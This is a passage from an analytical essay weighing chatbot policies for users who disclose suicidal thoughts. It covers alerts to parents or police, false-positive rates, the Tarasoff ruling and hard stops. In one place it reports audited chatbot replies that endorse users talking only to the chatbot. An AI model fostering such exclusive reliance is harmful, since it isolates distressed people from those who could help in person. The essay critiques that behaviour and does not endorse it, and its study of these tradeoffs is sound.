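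Suppose that half of the 10% whom the company would escalate stop disclosing, along with a tenth of everyone else. The high-risk people who still disclose receive a benefit of 5 each (1 for the conversation and 4 for the alert), and the others who still disclose receive 1. The average is 1.06 per person, compared with 1.00 without alerts. If the same total loss of 14% were spread evenly, the average would be 1.20. The uneven loss therefore removes more than two-thirds of the gain, and the gain would disappear if 62% of the high-risk group stopped disclosing.

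A company could measure its overall loss of disclosure accurately and still badly misjudge the policy if it didn't know who had stopped disclosing. In the uneven example, 860 of every 1,000 people who used to disclose still do, and the share of them at high risk falls from 10% to under 6%. The company's records would show fewer and milder disclosures, and it could take both changes as signs that its users were doing better.

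Simple counts have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people are at risk and half disclose it, so the chatbot flags 500. If a harsher policy cuts disclosure to 30%, it flags 300, although just as many people are at risk. It would also flag 300 if the number at risk fell to 600 and half still disclosed. A company that softened its policy and regained users' trust might see flags rise from 300 to 500 and be wrongly suspected of having made its chatbot more dangerous.

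Regulators will soon have many such counts. According to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, nearly a dozen American states have recently passed laws that require chatbot operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and most also require them to report how many referrals they make. Hanson's main worry is that software misses passive thoughts. In one test, a language model treated musing about death as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Missing such comments lowers the reported totals, which will fall further if alerts push more people towards making them.

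### Base rates and false positives

Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how often the people flagged are in danger. Suicide is rare, even among people who think about it often. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, describe a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years. Those who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who had reported none, but 99.7% of the near-daily group did not.

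When an outcome is rare, even a very accurate test produces mostly false positives. Teismann and colleagues quote a calculation for an imaginary test that correctly identifies 99% of people who will die by suicide and 99% of those who will not. In a population with 13 suicides per 100,000 people, it would flag those 13 and about 1,000 others, so only 1.3% of the people flagged would die by suicide. In a group where one person in five would die by suicide, that figure would be 96%.

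Real tests are much less accurate. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment, mostly from health records. The algorithms flagged between 45% and 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Of all the people they flagged, between 6% and 17% did so. Many of the studies followed patients already at raised risk. Spittal and colleagues estimated that if an algorithm about as accurate as the best of these were used to predict suicide in the general population, one in every 1,000 people it flagged would die by suicide. They concluded that such algorithms are no better than older questionnaires, and not accurate enough to screen people or decide who gets priority for treatment.

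Predictions of suicide get worse as the period they cover gets shorter. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric ward, one of the groups at highest risk. Over a year, a typical risk assessment would wrongly flag about 77 patients for each one who died by suicide. Over a week it would wrongly flag about 660, and over a single day about 4,600. Someone who will die three months from now is still alive next week, so they count as a false alarm in a one-week prediction. Whether a police visit is needed depends on what a person will do in the next few hours, which nobody can predict well.

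A chatbot has some information that these algorithms lacked. A person who writes that they intend to die tonight has given a clearer warning than a list of past diagnoses, so the share of correct alerts may be much higher. OpenAI has not disclosed that share. Its 2025 estimates cover how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but not how many flagged users were in danger.

False positives also come from two different mistakes. Software may misread a novelist's draft as a confession, which a human reviewer can usually correct. Or it may correctly read a message from someone who would not have attempted suicide, and reviewers are much less help with that. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of clinicians' judgments about patients leaving hospital, in which about 80% of those judged to be at high risk did not go on to harm themselves, and 70% of those who did harm themselves had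 been judged not to be at risk. These clinicians had met their patients, while a reviewer at a chatbot company has only the text.

Counting an alert as a false positive whenever the person survives makes alerts look worse than they are. The person may have survived because of the alert, in which case the prediction was correct. Even someone who would not have died may have been in great distress and glad that somebody came.

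How many false positives are acceptable depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports an economic analysis of an algorithm for American primary care that correctly clears 95% of patients who are not at risk. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls would be worth its cost if at least 0.07% of the people flagged, or about one in 1,400, would otherwise die by suicide. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 0.2%, or one in 500. By this standard, Spittal's one in 1,000 would justify offering a safety plan but not therapy, if the two sets of figures cover similar periods.

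That analysis leaves out lost disclosure, which a safety plan hardly affects. It also counts the cost of the help rather than any harm to the person who gets it. For an alert, that harm matters more than the cost. If a company sends 77 needless alerts for each one that reaches somebody in danger, the benefit to that person has to outweigh the combined harm to the other 77. This condition is easy to meet for a helpline number, which does very little harm, but hard to meet for a police visit unless the person has plainly said that they are about to act.

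### Does one preventable death outweigh lost candour?

Many people who favour escalation would accept these figures and still say that saving a life matters more than keeping a confidence. The California Supreme Court gave the classic statement of this view in the Tarasoff case. It accepted that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings, but called this "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". It thought the danger to the victim's life far outweighed the damage to the patient, which it considered speculative. The court did not want therapists to report threats routinely, since patients carry out few of them, and it said that any disclosure should be discreet. It also distinguished warning somebody from locking the patient up, which required far stronger proof in California.

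In the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, Justice Mosk agreed with the result but argued that therapists should have a duty to warn only after actually concluding that a patient was dangerous, because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. Justice Clark dissented and thought that a duty to disclose threats would greatly impair treatment.

Suicide prevention has an argument similar to the majority's. Teismann and colleagues describe a precautionary principle, proposed by Obegi, under which a clinician may act on a serious and plausible threat that nobody can quantify. The principle rests on the value judgment that doing nothing about a possible death is unacceptable, so it doesn't depend on an accurate prediction. OpenAI gives much the same reason for its alerts to parents. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that someone who intends to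 die needs a human who is trained to assess the risk and can get them into care, and that chatbots do not make that connection.

The Tarasoff argument applies only partly to suicide. Under Tarasoff, one person loses confidentiality to protect another. With suicide, the alert is meant to protect the same people who may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts because of it, and they may lose more than privacy. If talking to a chatbot sometimes keeps a person alive, lost candour also leads to deaths.

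If we decide that a life matters a hundred times more than we first assumed, t and e are both multiplied by 100, but the limit on d stays the same because it depends only on their ratio. Someone who thinks that one preventable death outweighs any loss of candour must therefore believe that t is close to zero, meaning that the conversations themselves prevent hardly any deaths. If t is exactly zero, the limit is 100%, and an alert that helps a single person is worthwhile even if nearly everyone else stops disclosing.

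There is little evidence on whether talking to a chatbot helps prevent suicide. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. These accounts are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and the survey could not include users who had died by suicide. Miers, a law professor, and Yeh, a law student, are also arguing for less liability, so they have a reason to favour encouraging examples. The evidence that talking helps is better when the listener is a clinician. Teismann and colleagues report an initial study in which inviting patients to tell the story of their crisis reduced suicidal thoughts more than a standard risk assessment did. It is not known whether a chatbot can do the same.

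### What each policy trades away

The main policies differ in what they do to the conversation, who else finds out, and which users have most reason to go quiet.

| Policy | The conversation | Who else learns of the risk | Who is most likely to stop disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Ends | Nobody | People who wanted to talk |
| Referral with continued talk | Continues | Nobody | Probably few, if the chatbot does not keep repeating the referral |
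| Asking about barriers to help | Continues | Nobody | Probably few |
| Limits stated in advance | Continues | Depends on the limits | People who had assumed secrecy |
| Opt-in contact | Continues | Somebody the user chose | Few, since people who object need not sign up |
| Notification only at imminent risk | Continues | A relative or the emergency services | People close to an attempt |
| Stricter rules for minors | Continues or ends | Usually a parent | Teenagers who fear a parent's reaction |

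Adam Raine's father, Matthew, wants the strictest rule for minors, a hard stop. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Raine (2025) says that ChatGPT should not have any conversations about self-harm with minors. He sees "no benefit or value" in letting these conversations continue when the risk is so high, and adds that they take the place of real people who could step in. In terms of the formula, he thinks that t is zero or worse for these users, which is understandable given what he alleges ChatGPT told his son.

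A hard stop alerts nobody, so it is better than continuing the conversation only if the conversation does harm or keeps people from turning to someone who could help more. If talking to a person helps five times as much as talking to the chatbot, and the chatbot does no harm, a hard stop is better only if it leads more than one in five of the users it cuts off to talk to a person they would not otherwise have told. Nobody knows the real share. Many of these users turned to a chatbot because they were reluctant to tell a person, which suggests that the share is low, though it could be higher for a teenager whose parents are in the next room.

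Morrin cautions against assuming that a hard stop is harmless. People who leave psychotherapy early tend to do worse, and when a crisis call drops unexpectedly, the caller may miss the calming effect of the conversation and any follow-up. Morrin concedes that this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule does harm, and proposes supervised experiments that compare different ways of disengaging. Miers and Yeh expect fear of lawsuits to produce more hard stops regardless of the evidence. Hanson found that none of the new state laws specifies when a chatbot should end a conversation, so companies have to decide for themselves.

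A company can refuse harmful requests without a hard stop. Whiteside, interviewed in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), wants chatbots never to discuss methods or romanticise suicide, but also to help people get through the next ten minutes. Someone who only wants to say how they feel could still do so with a chatbot that refuses in this way.

**Referral with continued talk** is the baseline in the formula. It loses the fewest disclosures of any policy that still points people to help, but it leaves the next step to the user. Wilcox objects that a phone number may do nothing for somebody who has already decided to die.

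How the chatbot accepts a user's refusal to seek help also matters. In their audit, Nepal and colleagues distinguished replies that merely tell users they don't have to seek help from replies that endorse talking only to the chatbot. The first kind leaves users free to turn to other people later, but the second could make the conversation less valuable the longer it goes on, because users may come to rely on a chatbot that cannot help them in person.

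**Asking about barriers.** A chatbot could ask why the user does not want help, as Koko did in the trial that modestly raised reported use of crisis services. This makes the conversation more useful without telling anyone else, so it gives people little reason to withhold their thoughts. In the uneven example above, alerts raised the average value from 1.00 to 1.06. A chatbot that made its conversations 6% more useful would do just as well without losing half of the people at highest risk. This is a reason to try improvements like this before alerts, though they do nothing for someone who will not answer the question.

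Whiteside would go further and have the chatbot connect the user directly to 988, with the companies helping to pay for the extra counsellors. The user would still have to agree, so disclosure should fall only slightly, and a trained person would join when a phone number alone might not be enough. Most suicidal crises are brief, as she points out, so getting someone through the next hour can matter a great deal.

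Whether explaining the rules early does more good than harm depends on what users already believe. Suppose that of every 100 people at risk, 30 wrongly believe that any mention of suicide brings the police, and 20 don't know that alerts exist. If the explanation persuades a third of the 30 to speak and a third of the 20 to keep quiet, the company gains ten disclosures and loses about seven. The explanation might still do more harm than good if the seven were closer to an attempt than the ten. Ni and Yang propose an untested alternative to refusals that begins with this kind of explanation.

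A company that kept its alerts secret would avoid deterring users only until the first people affected told others. People would then know that the company sends alerts but not when, and they may imagine a much harsher policy than the real one. Apart from these effects, companies have reason to be open because people can't sensibly decide what to tell a chatbot without knowing who else may find out.

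The drawback of opt-in contact alerts is that they reach few people. If 5% of disclosers had signed up, and the company escalated one in ten of those, the average value would rise only to 1.02. Sign-up would have to reach 15% to match the 1.06 from alerts imposed on everyone. Both figures assume that people who sign up are in as much danger as those who don't, which clinicians doubt.

Trusted Contact lets the user remove the chosen person at any time, and OpenAI tries to review each case within an hour. Someone who has decided on suicide can therefore remove the contact first, and an hour is a long delay when a crisis may last only a few hours. But Trusted Contact is probably the best form of alert available for people who are worried about a future crisis and still want to be stopped.

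A company could restrict alerts to people who seem about to act. Suppose this reassured the other 90% enough that they all kept disclosing, but half of the highest-risk tenth still went silent. The average value would be 1.15, compared with 1.06 if the alerts also silenced a tenth of the lower-risk group. The policy would still break even with four-fifths of the highest-risk group silent. This is the strongest case for a narrow rule, but it works only if users believe that the company will keep to it.

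Deciding what counts as imminent is hard. An expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) thought that chatbots should not penalise people for sharing how they feel, but that a user who keeps bringing up suicide from many angles might justify a different kind of flag. The expert cared less about exactly where the limits fall than about having an agreed process, in which specialists set them and a medical association or legislature endorses them.

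Teismann and colleagues describe another test, proposed by Large and Ryan, that does not depend on prediction. Clinicians may override a patient's wishes only if the patient cannot understand the situation, see how it applies to them, weigh the options and express a consistent choice. High risk alone isn't enough. Samaritans uses a similar test before calling an ambulance without consent. But despair narrows a person's thinking, so clinicians disagree about how many suicidal people pass. A reviewer would also struggle to apply the test to a chat log because, as Morrin notes, two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. A company that adopted the test would probably need a trained person to talk to the user before alerting anyone.

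Even a well-chosen threshold would miss some people. In studies that Teismann and colleagues cite, between 11% and 17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. A policy that applies only after a user mentions suicide cannot reach them.

**Stricter rules for minors.** Sam Altman wrote in September 2025, in a post quoted in IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". The case for treating teenagers differently is partly about who should decide, since most people accept that parents may overrule a 14-year-old in ways that nobody may overrule an adult. A parent can also do more than most contacts, such as locking away medicines and staying up overnight. If an alert to a parent adds 8 instead of 4, the limit on lost disclosure rises from 28.6% to 44.4%.

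Disclosure may also fall more among teenagers, because many of them keep quiet to avoid worrying or upsetting their parents. A few are in danger from a parent. A rule for minors could let a trained reviewer choose a different adult to contact, but a reviewer who has only the chat may not learn that the home is unsafe.

What triggers an alert matters as much as the user's age. According to CBS News, OpenAI first pledged to try to contact the parents of any user under 18 with suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if it could not reach them. When it launched the alerts two weeks later, it described a higher threshold, signs of acute distress. A rule covering all suicidal thoughts would also send an alert about a teenager with a passing wish to be dead, who could be harmed most by a parent's frightened reaction because that teenager is the least likely to need rescue.

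Teenagers can also unlink their account from a parent's, but OpenAI then tells the parent, which is a mild form of alert. When the company cannot tell how old a user is, it plans to apply the teenage settings. That protects minors who lie about their age, but some adults will get rules designed for children, and an adult who discovers this during a crisis may say no more.
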